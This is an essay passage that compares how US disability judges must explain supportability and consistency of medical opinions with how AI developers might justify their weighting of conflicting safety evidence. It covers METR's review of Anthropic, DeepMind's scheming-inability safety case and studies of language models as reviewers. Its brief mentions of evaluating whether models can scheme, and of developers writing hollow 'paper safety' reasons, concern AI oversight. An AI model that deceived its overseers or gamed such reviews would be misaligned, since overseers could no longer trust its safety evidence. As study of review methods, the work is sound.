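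The August risk report had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review, but thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so when the August report came out. In September, Anthropic restated a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would get access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what employees have. An evaluator with that access could ask participants in the next survey what they meant by their answers.

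## A working rule on supportability and consistency in US disability decisions

METR could dispute Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had chosen to publish much of it. By contrast, officials who decide US disability claims must explain in writing, when medical opinions about a claimant conflict, how they considered the supportability and consistency of each source's opinions. A claimant who loses can ask a federal court to check the explanation, and the courts' decisions show how much explanation a reviewer needs.

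### What adjudicators have to explain

To qualify for benefits, a person must be unable to do substantial work because of a medical condition that will probably last at least a year or result in death. The Social Security Administration (SSA) makes the first decision through its own staff and state agencies. A claimant who loses can eventually get a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the SSA. The file may contain medical opinions from the claimant's own doctors, from an examiner the SSA chose, and from SSA consultants who only read the records. These opinions are statements about what the claimant can still do, such as how long they can sit.

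The rule for weighing these opinions is 20 CFR 404.1520c, the Social Security Administration's *How we consider and articulate medical opinions and prior administrative medical findings*. It covers claims filed from 27 March 2017. No opinion receives automatic weight, whoever wrote it, and adjudicators consider five factors:

1. **Supportability:** how well the source's objective medical evidence and explanations support the opinion.
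2. **Consistency:** how well the opinion agrees with evidence from other medical and nonmedical sources.
3. **Relationship with the claimant:** how long, how often and why the source treated the claimant, what tests it ordered, and whether it examined them at all.
4. **Specialisation:** whether the opinion falls within the source's specialty.
5. **Other factors:** for example, whether the source knew the rest of the file, and whether later evidence has made the opinion more or less persuasive.

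Adjudicators must state how persuasive they find every medical opinion and explain how they considered supportability and consistency. They don't normally have to explain the other three factors, but if two or more opinions on the same issue differ and are equally well supported and consistent, they must also explain the most persuasive of those factors. If one doctor gave several opinions, a single analysis can cover them all. The agency set these limits because many files are too long for adjudicators to discuss every factor for every opinion.

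The Social Security Administration asks for more in its instructions to staff. *Articulation Requirements for Medical Opinions and Prior Administrative Medical Findings* (2017) advises them to explain the remaining factors in most situations. *Evaluating Medical Opinions and Prior Administrative Medical Findings* (2017) extends consistency to conflicts within one source's own evidence, so it overlaps with supportability. If a doctor reports severe limitations but her own notes describe normal examinations, an adjudicator could discuss the mismatch under either factor.

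### The rule it replaced

Under a 1991 rule, adjudicators gave a treating doctor's opinion "controlling weight" if it was well supported by accepted clinical and laboratory techniques and not inconsistent with other substantial evidence. Courts had developed the idea earlier, reasoning that a doctor who treats a patient over time has more opportunity to observe them.

In *Woods v. Kijakazi*, Judge Nguyen (2022) describes how the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering western states, ranked medical sources for nearly 40 years. Treating doctors came first, then doctors who had examined the claimant, then doctors who had only read the records. If other evidence contradicted a treating or examining doctor's opinion, an administrative law judge needed "specific and legitimate" reasons to reject that opinion.

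The Social Security Administration's *Revisions to Rules Regarding the Evaluation of Medical Evidence* (2017) explains why the agency abandoned this approach. Many people now get care from several providers and have no single long-term doctor. The agency also thought that courts were reweighing the evidence themselves instead of asking whether enough evidence supported its decision. When the agency gave inadequate reasons for rejecting an opinion, some courts went further and accepted the opinion as true, which could lead them to order benefits.

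The agency was also concerned about bias. It quoted a Supreme Court decision about private benefit plans, which observed that a plan's consultant may have an incentive to find a claimant "not disabled", while a treating doctor may favour "disabled" in a close case. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, had recommended ending controlling weight. ACUS (2017) expected the new rules to make decisions more consistent and reduce litigation costs.

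The agency made supportability and consistency the main factors because, in its experience since 1991, they mattered most and were more objective than a doctor's relationship with the claimant. A treating doctor's opinion already had to pass these two tests to receive controlling weight. The main change was therefore that adjudicators now apply them to every medical opinion, with no presumption in favour of treating doctors.

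### Objections to the new rule

The agency received 383 comments on its proposal. Many commenters wanted to keep the preference for treating doctors, and some feared the new factors would favour the agency's consultants. The proposal had listed familiarity with the file and understanding of agency policy as separate factors, and consultants usually have both. In response, the agency moved these into "other factors". It also added the provision on later evidence, which can make a consultant's earlier finding less persuasive.

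Public comments also led the agency to broaden adjudicators' duty to explain their decisions. The proposed rule would have let them leave out their reasons for rejecting many opinions from professionals such as clinical social workers, who don't meet the agency's strictest licensing criteria. Several commenters, including members of Congress, objected, and some warned that adjudicators could dismiss important evidence without giving a reason. The final rule applies the duty to opinions from all medical sources.

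Other commenters thought that explaining only two factors would tell claimants and courts too little, and that judging "persuasiveness" would be more subjective than assigning weight. The agency replied that the old system was already unclear, because adjudicators described weight with words such as "significant", "great" and "little". It expected the new explanations to be clear enough to avoid an increase in appeals. But the new rule has no scale for persuasiveness either, so two judges who write "partially persuasive" may mean different things.

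Another objection was that a long medical record is more likely to contain inconsistencies because many conditions get better and worse. The agency agreed this could happen and promised to cover it in training. Some commenters also wanted the agency's consultants to disclose which records they had read and how long they had spent on each file. Section 404.1520c doesn't require this, although the information would help a judge assess supportability, just as the length of a red-team exercise helps in assessing how well its findings are supported.

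### Conflicts that courts left to the judge

A court that reviews a disability decision checks whether the administrative law judge applied the right legal standard and whether the findings are supported by "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The court doesn't decide afresh whether the claimant is disabled. If the evidence allows more than one rational interpretation, the administrative law judge's interpretation stands.

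In *Woods*, a psychologist examined Leslie Woods and found marked and extreme limitations in areas including memory and concentration. The judge rejected this opinion because another doctor had recorded normal cognition and memory. Woods's income had also not fallen significantly since she said her disability began, although she was raising a teenager and dealing with her mother's medical problems. The Ninth Circuit found these reasons sufficient and upheld the denial. It held that the 2017 rule had ended the ranking of doctors and the requirement for "specific and legitimate" reasons, but that judges still had to explain why they found an opinion unsupported or inconsistent.

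Woods's counsellor had ticked a box agreeing with the psychologist. The court held that the judge could reasonably reject this second opinion because the counsellor gave no explanation. Her treatment notes didn't discuss memory or concentration. An AI expert who endorses a colleague's warning without giving reasons similarly adds little to it.

The conflict was harder to resolve in a Fourth Circuit case from July 2025. Dawn Drumgold's counsellor had ticked boxes indicating that she would miss work more than three times a month and had a marked inability to follow work rules. An examiner chosen by the agency also found marked problems with attendance. Two evaluators who reviewed the records thought her limitations were only moderate, and her primary-care doctor had often recorded her depression as in remission.

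The judge found the counsellor only partially persuasive. The forms didn't explain her conclusions, and she had withheld her therapy notes on privacy grounds without providing a detailed summary. Her opinion also conflicted with most of the other evidence. The judge rejected the examiner's conclusion because the examiner's own findings, such as average attention and concentration, didn't support it.

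The court upheld the denial by two votes to one. Judge Richardson (2025) reasoned in *Dawn Drumgold v. Commissioner of Social Security* that when many sources agree and one differs, it makes sense to question that one. This is a reasonable starting point, but it oversimplifies the conflict in Drumgold's file. The examiner had agreed with the counsellor about attendance, and the two evaluators had worked from the same records, so their opinions were not fully independent.

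Judge Gregory dissented. He thought the counsellor's two letters, which described years of therapy and Drumgold's mood swings, were enough to serve as the summary, and that demanding more could penalise a patient for keeping her therapy private. He also objected that the judge had not explained how driving, shopping and watching television showed that Drumgold could work a full day. The second objection is stronger, because brief activities at home are a poor proxy for sustained work. The majority replied that the judge had treated these activities as only part of the evidence.

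Paul Cropper's case, which the Eighth Circuit decided two months before Drumgold's, concerned a form on which a psychiatrist had ticked boxes for marked or extreme limitations in 17 of 21 areas. The judge found the form inconsistent with Cropper's treatment, which consisted of medication and no significant outpatient therapy. The judge also found it unsupported by the psychiatrist's own notes, which described relatively intact mental functioning and a patient who went fishing, saw friends and took trips. Cropper argued that this explanation was too cursory. In *Cropper v. Dudek*, Judge Loken (2025) wrote that brevity was no reason to overturn the decision, especially as its earlier sections had reviewed the psychiatrist's notes in detail.

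### When the court can't follow the reason

Joshua Bailey, a former call-centre worker in Ohio, had back pain and headaches. His doctor wrote that he could sit for only 20 minutes at a time and would probably miss more than four days of work a month. The administrative law judge rejected this opinion in one sentence, saying the limitations were "not consistent" with Bailey's relatively mild mental health problems or his "normal to mild physical examinations".

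In *Bailey v. Comm'r of Soc. Sec.* (2022), Magistrate Judge Knapp could not tell whose examinations a sentence in the administrative law judge's decision referred to. The sentence was about supportability if Bailey's doctor had done the examinations, and about consistency if other people had. On 23 June 2020 the doctor found pain, spasms and reduced movement in Bailey's neck and back, but a pain specialist who saw him the same day recorded normal movement in the neck. The administrative law judge described what appeared to be the specialist's examination and never mentioned the doctor's.

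The agency's lawyers gave the court better reasons for the decision. They noted that the doctor had used a checkbox form. A month earlier, he had asked in his notes why he was completing it for a patient he had seen only for a physical and for anxiety. Knapp refused to rely on these reasons because the judge hadn't given them. She recommended that the district court send the case back so that the judge could explain both factors. Bailey could still lose after a new explanation, but he would know the judge's reasons and could contest them.

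### How much a court will fill in

Courts don't insist on the exact words of the rule. *Knapp* accepted that a judge can explain supportability without using the term, as long as a reader can follow the analysis. In *Woods*, the judge had called the psychologist's opinion "not supported" by the record when he meant that it conflicted with other evidence. The court accepted this because the meaning was clear from context, but it asked judges to use "supported" and "consistent" precisely in future.

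A court will also look for reasons elsewhere in the decision, as it did for Cropper. In Drumgold's case, the judge supported a short statement about inconsistency with a list of citations. In an earlier case, a judge's citation of medical records alone had not been enough. Richardson distinguished that case because Drumgold's judge had also written pages analyzing the other evidence. Knapp also searched the rest of Bailey's decision, but found nothing that made the reason clearer.

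The Fourth and Eighth Circuits disagree about how closely to check each factor. The Fourth Circuit asks whether substantial evidence supports the judge's findings on supportability and on consistency, and sends a case back only if an error was harmful. The Eighth Circuit asks whether the judge adequately analysed both factors, and applies the substantial-evidence test only to the larger conclusions that depend on them. Loken thought that testing each factor separately would make review more complex, which would defeat one purpose of the 2017 rule.

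The Fourth Circuit's approach is more useful for AI safety cases. A reviewer who checks only the overall conclusion may approve a case with a badly flawed argument because other evidence makes the conclusion plausible. METR avoided this by publishing its objections to Anthropic's survey even though it agreed with the conclusion. Under Knapp's approach, Anthropic also couldn't have defended its original reasoning with the later evidence that persuaded METR.

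### Putting the two questions to AI evidence

A reviewer can ask about supportability and consistency for each of the main kinds of AI evidence:

| Source | Supportability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | Do the logs show skilled attempts, and how often does the team succeed on a model known to have the capability? | Do benchmarks, trials or incidents suggest a capability that the team missed? |
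| Benchmark result | Do the tasks represent the real ability, and did anyone check for leaked answers and cheating? | Do people who use the model for real work get similar results? |
| Expert opinion | What data and reasoning does the expert give for the conclusion? | Does evidence the expert had not already seen agree with it? |

The comparison with medical opinions fits benchmarks least well. A benchmark score resembles a laboratory result, which the disability rule treats as objective evidence that may support an opinion. The opinion is the conclusion someone draws from the score, such as that a model can't help a novice. A developer that explains only why a benchmark is well designed therefore leaves out how the score supports that conclusion, which is the part that most needs explaining.

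*Bailey* also suggests a simple check on wording. Suppose the developer in the invented uplift case wrote:

> We did not find the expert panel persuasive, because its concerns were not consistent with our generally reassuring test results.

A reader can't tell which tests the developer means, and the sentence hides the high benchmark score, which agreed with the panel. With a few more invented details, a better version would be:

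> Seven of nine experts were worried, but they did not explain how a novice would get from the model's answers to a finished weapon, so we consider their opinion weakly supported. Their opinion is consistent with the benchmark score, which some of the experts may have seen, but inconsistent with the red team's failure to get dangerous help in three weeks.

The new version lets a reviewer challenge the developer's reasoning, for example by asking whether anyone had invited the experts to describe the route.

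The lesser factors carry over too. The closest equivalent of a doctor's relationship with a patient is a tester's access to the model. This includes how long they had, how often they returned and whether they used the model or only read the company's results. Under the disability rule, a source's familiarity with the rest of the evidence can make an opinion more persuasive, and an expert who has read everything may well reach a better conclusion. But, as with the panel in the uplift case, that expert's agreement with the evidence then adds less support.

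### Limits of the analogy

An AI developer often designs the tests, employs the people who run them, weighs the results and earns money if the model is released, whereas an administrative law judge doesn't write the medical opinions or gain personally if a claimant loses. But the Social Security Administration employs both the judges and some of the consultants whose findings they weigh. It addresses this by giving those findings no automatic preference. A company could adopt the same policy for its in-house evidence, but its own staff would still apply it.

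Disability judges also apply a legal standard they can't change. The law defines disability, and the agency's regulations set out a five-step test for it. AI developers mostly choose their own definition of acceptable risk and can revise it, as OpenAI did with its framework while deciding what protection Astra needed.

The biggest practical difference between disability decisions and AI safety cases is the right of appeal. A claimant knows about the decision, has a strong reason to challenge it and can appeal to a court that has the full record and can send the decision back. If a developer wrongly releases a dangerous model, the people at risk may not know that anyone weighed conflicting evidence. An outside reviewer usually sees only what the developer agrees to show and can't order it to reconsider. Requiring developers to write down their reasons would still help, but they would have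 less to fear from giving bad ones.

Even with a right of appeal, the courts' standard of review would be too lenient for catastrophic risks. In the invented uplift case, the chance that the model gives material help was between 27 and 41 percent. A reasonable person could read that evidence either way, so a reviewer who deferred as courts do would probably have to accept the developer's reading. Unresolved doubt also tends to favour denying a disability claim, because the claimant generally has to prove disability, but in a safety case it should count against release.

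Consistency also deserves less weight in AI safety when the question is whether a model can do something at all. Disability adjudicators assess what a person can do day after day, so one unusual examination among many normal ones may reasonably count for little. But if one red team reliably elicits a dangerous capability and its logs support the result, the model has that capability, even if ten other teams failed to elicit it.

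*Woods* also shows that anyone writing such a rule for AI would have to decide whether rejecting some sources should require stronger reasons than rejecting others. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that such a requirement favours those sources even if the rule never mentions weight. The court dropped the requirement because the agency wanted no such preference. An AI regulator might want one, because wrongly dismissing a warning can do far more harm than wrongly accepting it. It could then require developers to give more detailed reasons for discounting an alarming result than for discounting a reassuring one.

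## Whether having to state reasons improves review

Requiring AI developers to explain how they weighed conflicting evidence would take up their time and their reviewers' time, and could do nothing more than make safety cases longer. It would be worthwhile if decisions were right more often, reviewers agreed more often, or readers found mistakes more easily.

A rule could achieve one of these benefits without the others. Two reviewers may agree because the same persuasive explanation has misled them both. A reviewer may find a mistake that doesn't change the decision, as METR did when it found that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer but still agreed that the risk was very low. Accuracy is the hardest to measure in AI safety, because a model that causes no catastrophe after its release may still have been unsafe.

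No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether stating how evidence was weighted improves the review of AI safety cases. Outside reviews of DeepMind's and Anthropic's arguments show that people can find faults in written reasoning. But nobody gave a second group of reviewers the same evidence without the reasoning, so we can't tell how many of those faults reviewers would have found without it.

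### How an experiment could test stated reasons

Researchers could plant known faults in safety cases and randomly split reviewers into two groups. One group would read versions that state the weight given to each result and the reason for it. The other would read the same evidence and conclusions without the weights or reasons. The researchers could then compare how many faults each group found, how many false alarms it raised, how well its members agreed and how long they took. Some of the faults should be unrelated to the weighting, because a detailed explanation of three results could distract reviewers from a fourth that the developer left out.

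*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) uses a similar design to test software that reviews scientific papers. The researchers made some edits that damaged a paper's reasoning and others that left it sound. They compared the reviews of each edited version with those of the original on the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall score. A reviewer that follows the argument should respond to the damaging edits but not the harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the automatic reviewers could not, by themselves, assess whether a paper's logic was consistent.

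An experiment with human reviewers would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers find a planted fault 40 percent of the time without stated reasons and 60 percent of the time with them. If each person looks for one fault, the researchers would need about 97 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The six reviewers of DeepMind's case spent roughly four person-months on it, and at that pace 194 reviewers would spend almost 11 person-years. Short extracts would make the experiment practical, but reviewers would no longer have to find the relevant evidence in a long document, which is one of the hardest parts of a real review.

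### Disability decisions before and after 2017

The US disability system has years of data on a real duty to explain. If the 2017 rule had led judges to explain their decisions better, federal courts might have sent fewer cases back to the Social Security Administration.

The change took years to reach the courts because the rule covers only claims filed from 27 March 2017. The SSA publishes the ten most common reasons courts give for remands, and supportability first appears on the list in fiscal year 2021. A sensible comparison is therefore between 2017–2019, when courts were mostly reviewing decisions made under the old rule, and 2023–2025.

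According to SSA's *Court Remands and New Court Cases Filed*, courts remanded an average of 9,392 cases a year in the earlier period and 9,985 in the later one, a rise of 6 percent. New court cases fell by 19 percent, from an average of 17,963 a year to 14,516. Dividing remands by new cases doesn't give a reliable remand rate, because a case can stay in court for years. In fiscal year 2022, for example, courts remanded 14,856 cases while claimants filed 12,789 new ones.

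The reasons for remands changed more than the number did. These are three of the reasons on the SSA's lists, as percentages of all the reasons that courts gave:

| Fiscal year | Treating doctor's opinion rejected without adequate explanation | Supportability inadequately explained | Consistency inadequately explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 16.9 | Not in top ten | Not in top ten |
| 2019 | 15.9 | Not in top ten | Not in top ten |
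| 2021 | 10.2 | 3.2 | Not in top ten |
| 2022 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| 2023 | Not in top ten | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| 2025 | Not in top ten | 10.8 | 8.6 |

Complaints about the two new factors replaced the old complaint as it became less common. The top-ten reasons that concern medical opinions judges overlooked or explained badly add up to 32.8 percent in 2017 and 33.2 percent in 2025. The comparison is rough, because the SSA changed its categories and the totals leave out reasons that didn't make the top ten.

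Judges must also explain how they evaluated a claimant's symptoms, such as pain. This duty is separate from weighing medical opinions, so it provides a partial check. Inadequate explanations of symptoms made up 10.4 percent of the reasons in 2017 and 9.9 percent in 2025. Neither this share nor the share for medical opinions changed much, so there is no sign that judges' explanations of medical opinions improved more than their explanations of symptoms. Even a clear improvement would have been hard to attribute to the duty to explain, because the 2017 rule also ended the preference for treating doctors.

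### Why the disability figures can't settle the question

The Administrative Conference of the United States had expected the new rule to reduce litigation costs. New court cases did fall, by 22 percent between fiscal years 2019 and 2024, but probably because fewer claimants reached the stage at which they could sue. Claimants normally have to go through the SSA's internal Appeals Council first, and SSA's *AC Remands as a Percentage of all AC Dispositions* shows that the council completed 144,193 cases in 2019 and 73,834 in 2024, a fall of 49 percent. There were about 18 new court cases for every 100 cases the council completed in 2024, up from about 12 in 2019. The council also sent back a larger share of cases itself, 18.05 percent in 2024 compared with 14.56 percent in 2019.

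The mix of claims changed too. *Daily Dose of Data from SSA* (2025), published by NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives, reports that administrative law judges approved 51 percent of claims in 2024, up from 45 percent in 2023. When judges approve more claims, fewer people are left to appeal, and their cases may differ from those of earlier years.

Staffing may also have an influence. The SSA had 1,430 administrative law judges in fiscal year 2017. Chronicle Legal's *Official SSA Data*, on a private site that republishes agency figures, lists 1,106 for 2025, although the two counts may use different definitions. With fewer judges, each could have less time to explain a decision, or the agency could issue fewer decisions.

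The courts don't all apply the same standard either, as the disagreement between the Fourth and Eighth Circuits shows. GAO's *Disability Programs*, a report by Congress's audit office, found that the share of disability cases courts remanded ranged from 36 to 62 percent between 1995 and 2005, long before the rule. A change of a few points after 2017 would be small compared with that variation.

Even a reliable remand rate wouldn't measure how accurate the original decisions were. A court can send a case back because the explanation is inadequate, without deciding whether the person is disabled. According to GAO, the SSA later approved most remanded claims, but partly because time had passed and new evidence had arrived. Someone whose back got worse during a two-year appeal may qualify by the end even if the original refusal was correct.

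A rise in remands could also mean that the rule was working. If judges have to discuss supportability and consistency separately, a court can more easily see when one of the discussions is missing or makes no sense. A fall could mean that judges were reasoning better, or that they had learned which sentences satisfy a court. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to have doctors and lawyers assess a sample of decisions from before and after the change without knowing the outcomes.

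### Do reviewers agree more when they use the same form?

Standard forms for recording doubts about a safety case, such as Defeater Cards, might help reviewers agree by making them judge the same things. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed how well two safety experts agreed when they used a simpler form. The experts' ratings came from a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues, in which a language model wrote about 170 defeaters for two safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage.

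The experts scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where in the argument it occurred and why it mattered. They gave 0 if the answer was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. For example, one defeater was that the cruise control relied on a radar and machine learning system whose internal workings nobody had analysed. It got 1 for "what", 0 for "where" because it didn't point to a particular claim, and 2 for "why".

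Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the two experts gave the same score, and *p*ₑ is how often they would have done so by chance, given how often each used each score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| What the experts scored | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
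|---|---|---|
| What the flaw was | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it occurred | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it mattered | −0.02 | 0.15 |

In both cases, the experts agreed least about the reasons. For the cruise control, they gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 defeaters (56 percent), while chance alone would have produced about 57 percent agreement. This is discouraging for a rule about stated weightings, because reviewers would mostly be judging whether the reasons are good enough.

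The low kappa somewhat overstates how much the experts disagreed. Both gave most of the reasons the top score, which makes chance agreement high, so kappa can be low even if their scores rarely differ by much. Nobody rated the defeaters without the form, so the form may have helped a little. The study involved only two experts, but it shows that two qualified people can fill in the same form and still disagree about whether a reason is good.

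Rohlinger and colleagues propose automating the scoring. They trained software on defeaters that both experts had scored the same way, and it achieved an average F1 score of 0.84, on a scale where 1 means no missed or wrong labels. Such software can apply the same standard to thousands of defeaters. However, it was trained and scored against the experts' labels, so it would repeat any mistake they shared. Training on agreed cases also gives it little guidance on the disputed ones, where a developer most needs help.

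### Language models as safety-case reviewers

The closest thing to an experiment on structured review used language models as the reviewers. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four models to review four published assurance cases, three about safety and one about security. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They judged each case on four criteria:

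- whether a reader can follow the argument from each claim to its evidence
- whether the structure is correct, with no circular reasoning or unsupported claims
- whether the wording is complete and clear
- whether the evidence is convincing enough to withstand defeaters

Yu and colleagues used three kinds of instructions. The plain version explained the notation and the criterion. The structured version also told the model to identify each issue, describe it and suggest a fix, and the third version added an example of a human review. Five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was, on scales from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

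Structured instructions made the reviews more informative. GPT-4o's average rating of whether a reader could follow the argument improved from 3.65 with plain instructions to 1.95 with structured ones and 1.5 with the example (lower is better). The other three models' ratings improved similarly.

The models had more to say about each case, but their verdicts still matched no better than chance. Yu and colleagues measured agreement on the quality scores with Fleiss' kappa, a similar statistic for more than two raters. Averaged over the four criteria, it was about −0.09 with plain instructions and almost exactly zero with either structured version.

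Some of the gain in informativeness came from the experiment's design. Reviews scored higher on the rating scale if they described issues and suggested improvements, which the structured instructions told the models to do. The person who rated the reviews could also have recognised the structured ones by their format.

Yu and colleagues had no full list of the faults in each case, so they couldn't calculate how many the models missed. They did know of a few, such as labels shared by different elements in two of the cases, and the models didn't always list all of these duplicates. The models also sometimes referred to elements that weren't in the case. DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified that a claim about preventing overdoses from a drug pump had no support. But that gap is visible in the structure of the argument, whereas a reviewer of conflicting evidence has to notice when a developer has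 given a real piece of evidence too much weight.

All four models came out between May 2024 and May 2025. Newer models are much more capable and may do better, but the experiment could show this only if it included known faults.

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), are sceptical of using language models to produce or assess assurance arguments. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* surveyed 14 works that proposed using the models to write arguments, find defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Only eight described a test of whether the method worked. Some tests were quizzes about notation, with answers available in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. But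 the examples in such tests came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating their training data.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of these studies demonstrated that the methods work. They also object to the usual reassurance that a person will check the output, because supervising a model is a different task from reviewing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest comparing language models with cheaper alternatives, such as giving human reviewers a checklist of common defeaters. A requirement to state reasons should also be compared with a checklist, which might find as many errors with much less writing.

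### What a requirement needs in order to work

A written reason improves a decision only if it exposes a mistake, someone notices the mistake, and that person can get it corrected. Suppose 100 safety cases each contain a serious error in weighing the evidence, stated reasons expose 60 of the errors, reviewers notice half of those, and developers correct half of what reviewers notice. Developers would then correct 15 errors. More detailed reasons that exposed 80 errors would raise the number to 20. If reviewers could instead require developers to correct every error they noticed, the number would rise to 30.

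Developers also need to know about the requirement before they start testing, so that they can record what each expert has read or measure how often a red team misses a known capability. They may not be able to recover that information afterwards. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticise AI safety cases for justifying a model after the company has built it. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing confirms only part of that safety.

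An independent reviewer needs enough time to follow the argument. Yu and colleagues describe an air traffic control safety case that runs to more than 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 other documents. They also cite the safety engineer Kelly, who calls extracting an argument from such a file "industrial archaeology". Reviewers who face too much of this work may check the presentation but not the reasoning. A page stating how the developer weighed the main results would reduce the work, but a long discussion of every factor for every test would add to it.

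Stated reasons can also bias reviewers. A developer could put its results and its weighting in separate documents so reviewers can form their own view first, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends. DeepMind's reviewers also expect companies to want quick reviews because of commercial pressure to release products, and a rushed reviewer is more likely to start from the developer's weighting.

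In disability cases, courts can reject decisions that are poorly explained. NOSSCR reports that in *Manning v. O'Malley*, a federal court in Texas set aside a refusal of benefits in 2024 because the judge hadn't explained supportability and consistency. According to the legal commentary site CaseMine, the Tenth Circuit sent back another case because the judge had mentioned only "deficits in memory" and concentration, although the doctor's report contained detailed and strikingly poor test results. The court could tell that the judge's summary was inadequate because it had the doctor's report.

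A reviewer's power can also be too weak to matter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi agreed that a judge had failed to explain the two factors, but it refused to send the case back over that error because the claimant hadn't shown that it caused any harm. Requiring proof of harm avoids pointless rehearings, but for AI it could make a requirement to state reasons almost unenforceable, because an outsider who can't see the confidential evidence will struggle to prove that a better explanation would have changed the decision.

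### How a requirement could fail

Developers may learn to write explanations that satisfy the rule without revealing anything. Feakins and colleagues describe the general problem as "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a system whatever its risks, and they cite Kelly's complaint about safety cases as "shelf-ware". Language models make this easier, because a company can now generate a fluent, specific-sounding reason for any weighting with almost no effort. Reviewers can therefore no longer treat careful prose as a sign of careful thought, and have to check the stated reason against the underlying results.

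The AI safety researcher Greenblatt has a more basic objection, according to Feakins and colleagues. He thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that companies should concentrate on collecting evidence. People who have to argue that a model is safe may well look for evidence that supports that conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Starting earlier would help, but the company would still want to release the model. A dissent report from another team, like the one in OpenAI's training guidelines, would address that incentive more directly.

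Reasons written after the decision are a particular problem, because a developer could release a model to make money and then look for a way of weighting the evidence that justifies the release. In Joshua Bailey's disability case, the court refused to rely on reasons that the agency's lawyers offered later.

A record made during the decision is harder to invent than one written afterwards. Gohar and colleagues recommend keeping the whole exchange of challenges and replies, including arguments the developer rejected, since an auditor can learn as much from these as from the ones it accepted. The record would be long, and most readers would need only the final page, but an auditor could check whether the stated reason appears in it before the date of the decision.

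Employees will write down fewer doubts if they expect to be punished for them. DeepMind's reviewers recommend a "no-blame safety culture" in which people accept challenge as healthy. Such a culture is hard to combine with a rule that holds named people responsible for their reasons. One option is to penalise a company for leaving out a doubt it knew about, but not for recording one that later turned out to be right.
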